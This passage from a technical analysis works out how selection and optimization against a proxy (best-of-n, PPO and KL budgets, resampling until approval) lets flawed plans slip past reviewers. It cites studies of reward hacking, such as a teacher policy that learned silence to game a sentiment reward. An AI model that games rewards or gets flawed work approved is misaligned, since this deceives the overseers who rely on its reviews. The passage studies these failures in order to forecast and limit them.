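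PPO does much worse than this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimated the highest achievable reward at each KL budget from the base model's samples alone. At every budget tested, best-of-n stayed close to the limit, while PPO and the related algorithm GRPO fell well short. Other training methods use KL more efficiently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) found that DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL in a test on the sentiment of generated text, even when PPO had the true rewards. *BOND* (2024) also improved on standard reinforcement learning, by training a policy to imitate best-of-n. So a planner trained with a newer method may achieve much more reward at 10 nats than the PPO policies of 2022 did.

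### Wasted KL and well-aimed KL

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL is a poor measure for comparing amounts of search across methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly change behaviour while adding little KL.

Kwa and colleagues give an extreme example of wasted KL divergence. Moving a share α of a policy's outputs to one output with base probability q adds about α·log(α/q) nats of KL divergence from the base model. They searched for text that the Starling reward model scores highly and found a sequence that the base model would produce about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

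*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a well-aimed change. A policy based on the language model Mixtral was trained to play a teacher in a conversation, with the sentiment of the student's replies, as rated by another model, as its reward. Its KL divergence from the base model was strictly limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating model scored this silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence was established, the base model also predicted more of it. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons. With 10 nats, the policy used almost all of the allowed divergence on the same switch to silence and partly succeeded.

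With the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. Methods should therefore be compared by total KL rather than KL per token. Over a plan of 2,000 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.005 nats per token, but it may be enough to change what kind of plan the model writes.

Developers don't necessarily cap KL during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is to use a small fixed KL penalty, and many recipes for training reasoning models use none. For a planner trained without a cap, a forecaster would have to measure the KL directly.

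### Two ceilings on the selected-error probability

The number of candidates and the KL divergence each limit how often a search can select something rare, though neither determines what it will select. A plan has a "hidden flaw" if it is bad and reviewers would approve it. Let q be the share of the base policy's outputs that have hidden flaws. Without search, q is the selected-error probability, which was 8% in the earlier table.

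Best-of-n can submit a plan with a hidden flaw only if at least one of its candidates has one. Therefore

selected-error probability ≤ 1 − (1−q)^n ≤ nq

The simpler bound, nq, also follows from the density n·u^(n−1). This density never exceeds n, so best-of-n cannot multiply any output's probability by more than n. A similar bound applies to quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the base policy's outputs.

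For other methods, the limit comes from the KL budget K. Suppose we sort all outputs into two groups, those with hidden flaws and the rest. Merging outputs into groups can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If p is the selected-error probability after optimization, then

p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ K

The left side grows as p rises above q, so the inequality sets a maximum for p. A slightly looser version is easier to calculate:

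p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q)

Best-of-60,000 uses about 10 nats, so the two ceilings can be compared at the same KL.

| Share q with hidden flaws | Ceiling for best-of-60,000 | Ceiling for any method using 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 5.8% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.006% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000006% | 39% |

If one in a million samples has a hidden flaw, an arbitrary optimizer with the same KL as best-of-60,000 could submit flawed samples 13 times as often. It can multiply their probability by more than 760,000, while best-of-60,000 can multiply it by at most 60,000. If the flaws are a thousand times rarer, the maximum rate of submitting them falls about a thousandfold for best-of-60,000, but only from 76% to 52% for an arbitrary optimizer.

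Both ceilings apply to the selected-error probability and not to the false-approval rate, which can be high even when the selected-error probability is tiny.

### When search reaches the ceilings

With best-of-n, the selected-error probability reaches its ceiling of 1 − (1−q)^n if the proxy ranks every plan with a hidden flaw above all other plans. Otherwise, it can be much lower. In the earlier table, the ceiling at n = 5 is 34%, but the selected-error probability is 1.2% because the proxy ranked good plans above most of the bad plans that reviewers would have approved.

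*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence exactly using groups of good and bad outputs. If we instead group plans by whether they have a hidden flaw, the total is the two-group divergence above plus the divergence from any changes within each group. A policy reaches the general ceiling only if that second term is zero, which means it multiplies the probability of every plan with a hidden flaw by the same factor and scales down all other plans equally.

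PPO is unlikely to use all 10 nats of its KL divergence to make errors more likely. But even if 8 nats came from other changes, the remaining 2 could raise the probability of a selected error from one in a million to as much as 18%, which is three times the ceiling for best-of-60,000.

How close a policy gets to the 76% ceiling depends on the proxy's scores. Suppose plans with hidden flaws all score 100 and every other plan scores 0. The policy that maximizes average proxy reward within 10 nats then reaches the ceiling, for an average score of 76. Best-of-60,000 averages only 5.8, because it uses only the ranking of the plans and not the size of the gaps between their scores. The evidence that best-of-n is nearly optimal therefore doesn't extend to a proxy that gives a few rare outputs enormous scores. For the same reason, PPO could improve average quality less than best-of-n at a given KL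 and still be more likely to submit a plan with a rare hidden flaw.

### The base rate

Either ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of q, and a q low enough to give a reassuring ceiling is very hard to confirm. If a tester checks N random plans from the base policy and finds no hidden flaws, q is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Keeping the best-of-n ceiling under 1% requires q below 0.01/n, so the tester must check about 300n plans without finding a hidden flaw. That is 300,000 plans for n = 1,000 and 18 million for n = 60,000.

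An arbitrary optimizer with 10 nats would have a ceiling of 1% only if q were below about 10⁻⁴³⁶, and no amount of testing could show that q is that low.

The tester also needs a better check than the reviewers' judgment, since reviewers by definition approve every plan that counts toward q. The plans must come from the model itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, because its training data can't rule them out. A clean record for human-written plans therefore doesn't show that q is small for the model.

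Both ceilings remain valid if q and K are averages over many tasks, as long as the test tasks are representative of those the planner will face. If the planner gets harder or less familiar tasks, q may be much higher than it was in the test, which would raise both ceilings.

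## Converting a reward gap into a rate of false approvals

A ceiling gives the highest selected-error probability that a given amount of search allows, but forecasting requires the actual probability. The proxy–gold gap doesn't determine that probability. Errors can become more common or much less common as the gap grows, because the gap is a difference between two averages, while the error rate depends on how often plans fall on the wrong side of the approval threshold.

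### A gap that doubles while errors nearly vanish

Suppose a plan's proxy score and gold reward are jointly normal, each with mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.7. A plan is bad if its gold reward is below zero, so half of all plans are bad. The planner uses best-of-n.

Among plans with score s, the gold reward is normal with mean 0.7s and variance 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The submitted plan's average gold reward is therefore 0.7 times its average score, which leaves a gap of 0.3 times the average score. The best score averages 1.54 at n = 10 and 3.24 at n = 1,000, so the gap grows from 0.46 to 0.97.

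The chance that a plan with score s is bad is Φ(−0.7s/√0.51), or Φ(−0.98s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the submitted plan, we average this chance over the distribution of the best score:

P(bad) = ∫ Φ(−0.98s) · n·φ(s)·Φ(s)^(n−1) ds

Here φ is the normal density. The integral gives a bad-submission rate of 9.4% at n = 10 and 0.12% at n = 1,000, so bad submissions become nearly 80 times rarer while the gap doubles. Using the average best score instead of integrating gives 6.6% and 0.07%, both too low. Searches with a poor best score produce more than their share of bad submissions. At n = 10, the best score is below 1 in only 18% of searches, but these produce 45% of the bad submissions.

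The same gold-reward curve is compatible with a very different error rate. Suppose the scores stay the same, but 19 plans in 20 have a gold reward 0.16 above the 0.7s that their score predicts, and the remaining one falls 3.11 below it. The variances and the correlation are unchanged, as are the average gold reward and the spread around it at every n. However, the submitted plan is now bad about 5% of the time at both n = 10 and n = 1,000. The curve alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.12% from one of 5%.

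Approval adds a second threshold. Suppose reviewers approve any plan that scores above 1, and the planner selects on the same score. The results for the original normal example are as follows.

| Candidates n | Gap | Submitted plan is bad | False-approval rate | Selected-error probability | Bad share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 9.4% | 55% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
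| 100 | 0.75 | 1.1% | nearly 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.12% | nearly 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The false-approval rate climbs to almost 100% because a long search almost always finds a plan that scores above 1, whether or not the plan is good. The bad share falls throughout. The selected-error probability rises at first, because reviewers reject most single random plans, and then falls as good plans replace the bad ones.

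At n = 10, the result depends a good deal on plans near the approval line, because 18% of submissions still fall below it. By n = 100, almost none do, and only the upper tail matters. Converting scores to errors therefore requires the joint distribution of score and quality both near the approval line and in the upper tail.

### Precision at the top of the score range

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct. It assumes only that the candidates for a task are independent draws and that no two scores tie. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and H the cumulative distribution of all scores. A correct candidate with score Y wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability H(Y)^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that winner, so

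P(correct) = n · p · E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

where the average is over the scores of correct candidates. The same probability can be written as E[η(Mₙ)], where Mₙ is the best of the n scores and η is the local precision, the share of correct candidates among those with a given score:

η(y) = p·g_c(y) / [ p·g_c(y) + (1−p)·g_w(y) ]

Here g_c and g_w are the score densities of correct and wrong candidates. In the normal example, η(s) is Φ(0.98s), and one minus this formula is the integral above. As n grows, Mₙ moves to the top of the score range, so the success rate approaches the local precision there if η converges.

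With coarse scores, the false approval rate reaches its limit early. If reviewers rate plans from 1 to 5, a fifth of plans get a 5, and 95% of those are good, then ten candidates include at least one 5 in 89% of searches. Once the planner has a 5, it is choosing at random among the fives, so 5% of its submissions are bad however many more candidates it draws.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the same probability in terms of ranks. If Q(u) is the share of good plans at proxy rank u, then

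P(good) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

At n = 64, almost half of all submissions come from the top 1% of ranks. Gui and colleagues also prove that if two versions of Q agree everywhere except in the top δ of ranks, their success rates differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^n. For δ = 0.1%, this bound is about 1 percentage point at n = 10 and 63 points at n = 1,000. Labels on ordinary plans rarely cover the top 0.1%, so they can be enough to estimate the error rate of a short search while leaving that of a long one mostly unknown.

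The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve contains the same information. It plots the share of good plans above a threshold against the share of bad plans above it, as the threshold moves. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on a given task, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on this curve and on p. If L is the slope of the curve at its strictest end, where almost nothing passes, accuracy under heavy search tends to

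L·p / (L·p + 1 − p)

If 60% of plans are good, getting the bad share down to 1% requires a slope of 66, meaning that a randomly chosen good plan must be 66 times as likely as a randomly chosen bad one to score at the very top. For checks that only accept or reject, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) similarly expresses the shortfall from ideal selection in terms of the two acceptance rates and p, without using average reward gaps.

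What happens at the top depends on the shape of the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals a bounded true quality plus an independent error. If quality is 1 for good plans and 0 for bad ones, normal errors eventually let search eliminate the bad plans, while heavy-tailed errors bring the bad share back to its starting level, much as Kwa and colleagues found. Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, fall in between, and success levels off at

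p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

where b is the scale of the error. With 60% of plans good and b = 1, the limit is 80%, so one submission in five stays bad under unlimited search. The gap in this case keeps growing without limit, because true quality can't exceed 1 while the proxy score has no maximum.

### A contest between two upper tails

In the normal example, search eventually removes the bad plans. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show when search instead favors them. If each candidate is correct with probability p, about np of n candidates are correct and n(1−p) are incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest among the incorrect ones.

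At small n, best-of-n selection roughly compares typical candidates. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, the winner comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the longer upper tail of scores. Yano and colleagues combine these two conditions into four phases.

| Phase | From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows without limit | Typical accuracy curve |
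|---|---|---|---|
| iA | Improves | Tends to 100% | Steady improvement |
| iB | Worsens | Tends to 100% | Fall, then rise |
| iiA | Improves | Tends to 0% | Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") |
| iiB | Worsens | Tends to 0% | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues had listed the same four shapes, and the contest explains each one. In a further, critical case, the tails match closely enough that accuracy approaches a value between 0% and 100%. When scores are normally distributed, this happens only if the two groups have identical distributions.

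If the scores are normal within each group, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect candidates, reward hacking occurs when

μc > μw and σw > σc

In plan review, correct candidates could easily score higher on average while the scores of incorrect ones vary more. Good plans may all be about equally convincing, while bad ones range from obviously broken to unusually polished.

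The earlier example is consistent with this condition, although its scores and gold rewards were also normal. Splitting those scores into good and bad plans produces two skewed groups with the same standard deviation, but the bad plans' scores have the shorter upper tail.

To estimate where accuracy turns, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Ignoring the difference in size between the groups, they set the two maxima equal:

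μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

Suppose half the candidates are correct, correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. Then n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. For the same numbers, Iyengar's exact formula gives an accuracy that rises from 50% to a peak of about 74% near n = 30, falls to 64% by n = 3,000, and returns to 50% only around n = 46,000.

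Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order crossover scale rather than the exact optimum, though they report that it lined up with the peak in their simulations. In this example, it marks neither the best amount of search nor the point at which search becomes worse than none. The approximation √(2 log n) overstates normal maxima at realistic n. For 3,000 draws it gives 4 standard deviations, while the true average is about 3.5. Accuracy also starts to fall well before the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one. Because the difference in spreads is squared inside an exponential, small errors in the estimates also change n* greatly.

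Gui and colleagues prove a more general version, which they call "scale beats shift". If the proxy's error is normal but its spread depends on true quality, heavy search eventually selects the quality level with the largest spread. This happens because, at an extreme score s, a larger spread changes the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while a higher mean changes it only in proportion to s. If bad plans have the largest spread, heavy search eventually does worse than random selection. In their simulations, results could get worse as n grew even when the proxy had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

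### How often the wrong tail wins

Yano and colleagues tested the account on 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 responses, and scored every response with six reward models. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Correct responses had the higher average score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of all cases, incorrect responses also had the larger spread of scores, which meets the condition for reward hacking.

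Yet overall accuracy usually kept rising. Yano and colleagues give full accuracy figures for four of the reward models, and with all four, accuracy was higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32. With the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.3% overall but fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred. Some fall is expected in a subset defined by reward hacking, but this one is large, and it doesn't show in the overall average.

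The condition can hold without harm if the turnover, n*, lies beyond any feasible search. Its value varies widely between reward models. Putting the average figures for one set of answers to school mathematics problems into the formula gives an n* of about 22 for a reward model called RAMO and about 10¹⁷ for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. The low value for RAMO agrees with Yano and colleagues' observation that reward hacking was particularly common with that model. The phase can also change with the reward model. On a set of competition mathematics answers, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model gave correct responses a larger spread than incorrect ones, which points to steady improvement.

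The spread is also an imperfect measure of the upper tail. RAMO's scores for the school mathematics answers were skewed toward low values for both correct and incorrect responses, with upper tails about three quarters as long as the lower ones. Some of the extra spread among incorrect responses may therefore come from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. The scores were also often not normally distributed. On competition mathematics answers from one model, the smallest Skywork model's scores passed a normality test on 45% of problems for correct responses and 23% for incorrect ones. The share of cases that meet the condition is therefore an uncertain guide to how often search will backfire.

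Gui and colleagues examined the top-scoring responses directly, using public data with 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on a benchmark of short Python programs. Accuracy with one of these models peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, adding a second candidate already lowered accuracy, and by n = 32 the losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

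Six out of 65 is much lower than 70.8%, but the two figures measure different things. Yano and colleagues' condition is about arbitrarily large n, whereas a pool of 32 responses contains almost no information about ranks within the top 3%.

Both studies compare outputs with a known right answer. Nobody has comparable labels for open-ended plans. The most similar task in these data is writing code, which is also where Gui and colleagues found all the failures.

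### Search among plans that have already passed

A system may also apply the approval check before the final choice, so that the planner submits the highest-scoring plan that passed. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this arrangement for a learned safety filter followed by a reward model. It defines safety hacking as returning an output that passes the filter but is unsafe. If nothing passes, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as an error. The probability of safety hacking is therefore the same as the selected-error probability.

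For any score t, let g be the chance that a single draw is good, passes the check and scores above t, and let h be the same chance for a bad draw. A bad plan is certain to win if no draw is of the good kind and at least one is of the bad kind, so

selected-error probability ≥ (1 − g)^n − (1 − g − h)^n

Similar reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − h)^n + (1 − g − h)^n. If t is the highest score of any good plan that passes, then g is zero and the lower bound becomes 1 − (1 − h)^n. This is the best-of-n ceiling with h in place of q.

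Small average errors in the filter and reward model do not guarantee a low rate of false approvals. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, where the bad one has probability ε and passes the check. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to √ε, so they vanish as ε does, but the probability of selecting the bad output still reaches the best-of-n ceiling. If ε is 0.001, 3,000 candidates are enough for a 95% chance of selecting the bad output.

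In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues split the error into the chance that at least one bad candidate passed the filter and the chance that such a candidate then outranked every good one. The chance of outranking grew with n and drove the rise in errors. Auditing only the filter would not reveal this chance, because it depends on how the reward model scores the bad candidates that pass.

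### From labels to error rates

A forecaster can calculate all three error quantities from each plan's proxy score, the reviewers' verdict on it, and whether it is bad. Finding out whether a plan is bad requires a more reliable check than the reviewers', such as a long expert audit or a trial run in a sandbox. The steps are as follows.

1. **Define "bad" before collecting anything.** The choice can matter more than the amount of search. In the normal example, moving the line from a gold reward of 0 to 1 raises the share of bad submissions at n = 10 from 9.4% to about 46%.

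2. **Draw a pool of K candidates for each of many tasks.** The candidates must come from the planner that will be used, and the scores from the proxy that it will maximize.

3. **Rank the candidates within each task.** On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Iyengar found that a verifier gave higher average scores on easier tasks. Pooling scores across tasks therefore made it look better at separating good patches from bad ones than it was within any one task.

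4. **Label from the top down.** If rank 1 is the worst candidate and rank K the best, a search over n candidates from the pool selects rank j with probability

   w(j) = C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n)

   where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 1,000 and n = 100, the top 44 candidates account for 99% of selections, and the other 956 hardly need labels.

5. **Get reviewers' verdicts on the same plans, shown as they would be in use.** Presentation can change the upper tail. Gui and colleagues had one reward model score the same mathematics answers in two input formats, and its accuracy peaked at n = 64 in one and n = 4 in the other.

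6. **Add up the weights.** The chance that the submitted plan is bad, b(n), is the total weight of the bad plans, averaged over tasks. The selected-error probability is the total weight of plans that are both bad and approved. Dividing it by b(n) gives the false-approval rate, and dividing it by the total weight of approved plans gives the bad share.

Adding up labels directly avoids assuming a shape for the tail. Iyengar used six attempts per task to forecast the success rate of best-of-16 on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 2.4 percentage points too high with the observed score distribution and 7.4 points too low with normal tails instead.

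Yano and colleagues avoid labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the higher one as the correct responses. This is reasonable when most high scorers are correct, but it would count a persuasive bad plan as a good one. Gui and colleagues' results also favour labels. They tried to predict where capping n would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.36 using the spread of the scores, 0.98 using labelled results from the upper ranks, and 0.97 using ordinary ranking accuracy, which also needs labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from having labels at all.

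Testing selected plans also takes far fewer labels than establishing a ceiling. Keeping the best-of-n ceiling below 1% took about 300n labelled random plans. If a tester instead runs the full search on 300 tasks and finds no submission that is both bad and approved, the selected-error probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes at most 300 labels for any n, although the planner still has to write and score 300n candidates. However, this result holds only for the proxy, reviewers and n tested, while the ceiling holds for any proxy.

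Other designs yield less.

| Plans that get labels | What they yield | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad plans planted among ordinary ones | False-approval rate | For the planted kinds of flaw |
| A random sample of approved submissions | Bad share, and the selected-error probability if the approval rate is known | For the search that produced them |
| All submissions from a full search, approved or not | All three quantities | At that n |
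| Top-ranked plans from pools of K, with verdicts | All three quantities | At any n up to K, with less precision near K |

Labels on rejected plans matter only for the false-approval rate, because the other two quantities count only bad plans that reviewers approved.

If reviewers or an automated check give scores, an approval threshold chosen on random plans soon rejects almost nothing as n grows. In the normal example, a threshold of 1 rejects 84% of random plans, 18% of best-of-10 submissions and practically no best-of-100 submissions. A safer rule is to approve only plans above the score beyond which local precision stays at, say, 99% or more. This keeps the bad share of approvals at or below 1% for every n. In the normal example this score is 2.37. Only 8% of best-of-10 searches produce a plan that scores this high, but nearly all best-of-1,000 searches do.

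A strict threshold reduces the share of problems solved when the planner has few candidates. In Iyengar's data, applying a threshold of 0.5 to a single attempt lowered the share of software problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no other attempt to use instead.

The rule also requires labels both near and above the threshold, because precision may not keep rising with the score. In the example where incorrect scores had the larger spread, precision peaks at 75% near a score of 2.8 and falls back to 50% by 5.3. No threshold in that example reaches 99% precision, and raising the threshold past the peak makes approvals less reliable.

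Thresholds also need resetting when the planner changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare incorrect answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's incorrect answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. That fell to nine after Iyengar reset the threshold for each of the two models so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This kind of reset requires new labels on the new planner's good plans, and it isn't possible for a check that only returns pass or fail, because such a check has no threshold.

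## What happens when plans are resampled until they pass

Many reviewers only approve or reject plans, without scoring them. The planner then can't pick a top-scoring plan, but it can keep drawing new plans until one passes. On any single task, this makes an approval more likely without changing how likely that approval is to be wrong. Approvals are more likely to be wrong when the planner faces harder tasks or learns from the reviewer's verdicts.

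### The ceiling on a single task

Let p be the share of the planner's draws that are good, τ the reviewer's approval rate on good plans (the true-approval rate), and f the false-approval rate. A draw is good and passes with probability pτ, and it is bad and passes with probability (1−p)f. The chance that it passes at all is the sum:

s = pτ + (1−p)f

The k-th draw is good and the first to pass with probability (1−s)^(k−1) · pτ. Adding this up over N draws gives

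P(a good plan passes) = (pτ/s) · [1 − (1−s)^N]

Iyengar proves the same formula for a planner that draws all N plans and then submits a random one of those that passed. The square bracket is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. Success therefore can't rise above

pτ / (pτ + (1−p)f)

This ceiling is one minus the share of approved plans that are bad. Replacing the first pτ in the formula with (1−p)f gives the selected-error probability, which therefore rises toward that share.

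Suppose one plan in ten is good, and the reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones.

| Draws allowed | Something passes | A good plan passes | A bad plan passes | Bad share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The reviewer's false-approval rate stays at 5%, but with 50 draws a third of tasks end with a bad plan approved. Drawing more plans after the first pass doesn't help, because a random choice among approved plans is no better than the first one. In Iyengar's tests on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as continuing to draw and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

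The bad share depends on τ and f only through their ratio. If a stricter reviewer approved half as many good plans and half as many bad ones, the bad share would stay at a third, but the planner would need about twice as many draws. Wrongly rejecting good plans therefore wastes work, but it makes approvals less reliable only if f doesn't fall in proportion. Cutting the bad share to 1% in this example would require lowering f from 5% to 0.1% while the reviewer still approved 90% of good plans.

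With few draws, a small f has little effect on success. Iyengar proves that the success rate is at most N·f lower than it would be with a reviewer who never approves a bad plan. For ten draws at f = 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

All of this assumes that a rejection has no effect on the next plan. A planner that revises its plan in response to the reviewer's objections breaks this assumption, and f may change from one attempt to the next. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a check that is reliable on isolated queries can still accumulate false acceptances when used repeatedly. The paper gives a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a chosen level, even if the generator adapts to earlier rejections.

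### Late passes on hard tasks

Across many tasks, the share of approved plans that are bad grows with the number of attempts. Plans for easy tasks pass early, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, for which a larger share of approved plans is bad.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, studied resampling until a program passes, using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used the problems' original tests as the reviewer and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. In one case, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

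They also built a simple model with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and the language model solves easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%. The tests approve every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On any attempt, 4% of the programs that pass are wrong if the task is easy, and 63% are wrong if it is hard. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, so the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Over all attempts together, that share rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with unlimited attempts, even though the tests stay the same.

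This gives a stopping rule. If a correct program is worth 1, a false approval −C and giving up 0, another attempt is worthwhile only while the expected share of passing programs that are wrong at that attempt is below 1/(1+C). With C = 1, the planner in this model should stop after two attempts, and with C = 4, after one. With C = 10, it shouldn't start. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in actual data. At C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even when computation was treated as free. False approvals rose steeply with more attempts for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

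*Mining or Synthesis?*, which derived the same effect for mathematics, also tested it with human checkers. The experiment sampled up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and compared them automatically with the reference answers. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 passing answers from each group. Every problem had at least one pass and one failure.

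| First pass | False, according to the PhDs | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| At attempt 3 or 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| At attempts 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, though the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance. The automatic check looked only at final answers, so a false pass could be a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Both language models got the trend right but found at most about half of the false passes that the PhDs found. A forecaster who used such a model to label plans would greatly underestimate the share of bad ones.

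Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers. Flawed solutions persisted however many samples the researchers drew, and they made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder benchmarks. Counting a problem as solved if any sample matched the reference answer, which amounts to resampling until one passes, produced a larger share of flawed solutions than picking one sample with a reward model.

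Harder problems can raise the share of passing programs that are wrong, even when the tests approve wrong programs at a similar rate. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B's programs against the public tests for two sets of programming problems, TACO and LiveCodeBench. The tests approved 12.1% of wrong programs on TACO and 10.8% on LiveCodeBench, and they rejected no correct ones. But 64.5% of the passing programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 24.0% on LiveCodeBench. These rates imply, by the formula for the bad share, that about 6% of the model's programs were correct on TACO and about 25% on LiveCodeBench.

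Difficulty can also affect the reviewer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. The judges approved fewer correct answers on harder problems, while their false-approval rate showed no clear trend. When τ falls and f doesn't change, the bad share rises further. Forecasts should therefore allow p, τ and f to vary together from task to task. When Iyengar did this for a language model that checks software patches, the average forecast error fell from 5.35 percentage points to 2.74.

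### Better planners and their mistakes

A better planner makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may approve a larger share of those that remain. Iyengar used samples released by Stroebl and colleagues to calculate the false-approval rate of the original HumanEval tests for 17 models. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking by false-approval rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy. Results were similar for ten models on MBPP, another set of Python problems. All of these models are now old, but the pattern held from the weakest to the strongest.

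Iyengar describes this as a replication of the 2024 work, but the two results concern different quantities and point in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher *bad share*, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. They concluded that a weak model often can't match a single attempt by a strong one, however many times it resamples. Both results can be true because a strong model writes so few wrong programs that few are approved even when its false-approval rate is high.

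The earlier normal example reproduces both results. In that example, a plan is bad if its gold reward is below 0, and reviewers approve any plan with a proxy score above 1. Suppose a better planner raises every plan's proxy score and gold reward by 1. The false-approval rate on single plans then rises from 2.6% to 8.3%, while the share of approved plans that are bad falls from 8.3% to 2.6%. The average proxy–gold gap doesn't change. A rising false-approval rate is therefore consistent with the 2022 finding that the gap barely depends on policy size.

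In this example, the false-approval rate rises because the approval threshold stayed fixed while all the scores rose. Raising the threshold from 1 to about 1.7 would restore the old approval rate for good plans and cut the false-approval rate to about 1%. In Iyengar's test with 19 reward models, resetting the thresholds removed the stronger model's advantage, which supports this explanation for reviewers that give scores.

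In Zhou and colleagues' tests, language models used as judges rejected wrong answers much less often when a stronger model had written them, and approved correct ones only slightly more often. Filtering out rejected answers therefore helped weaker generators more. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one.

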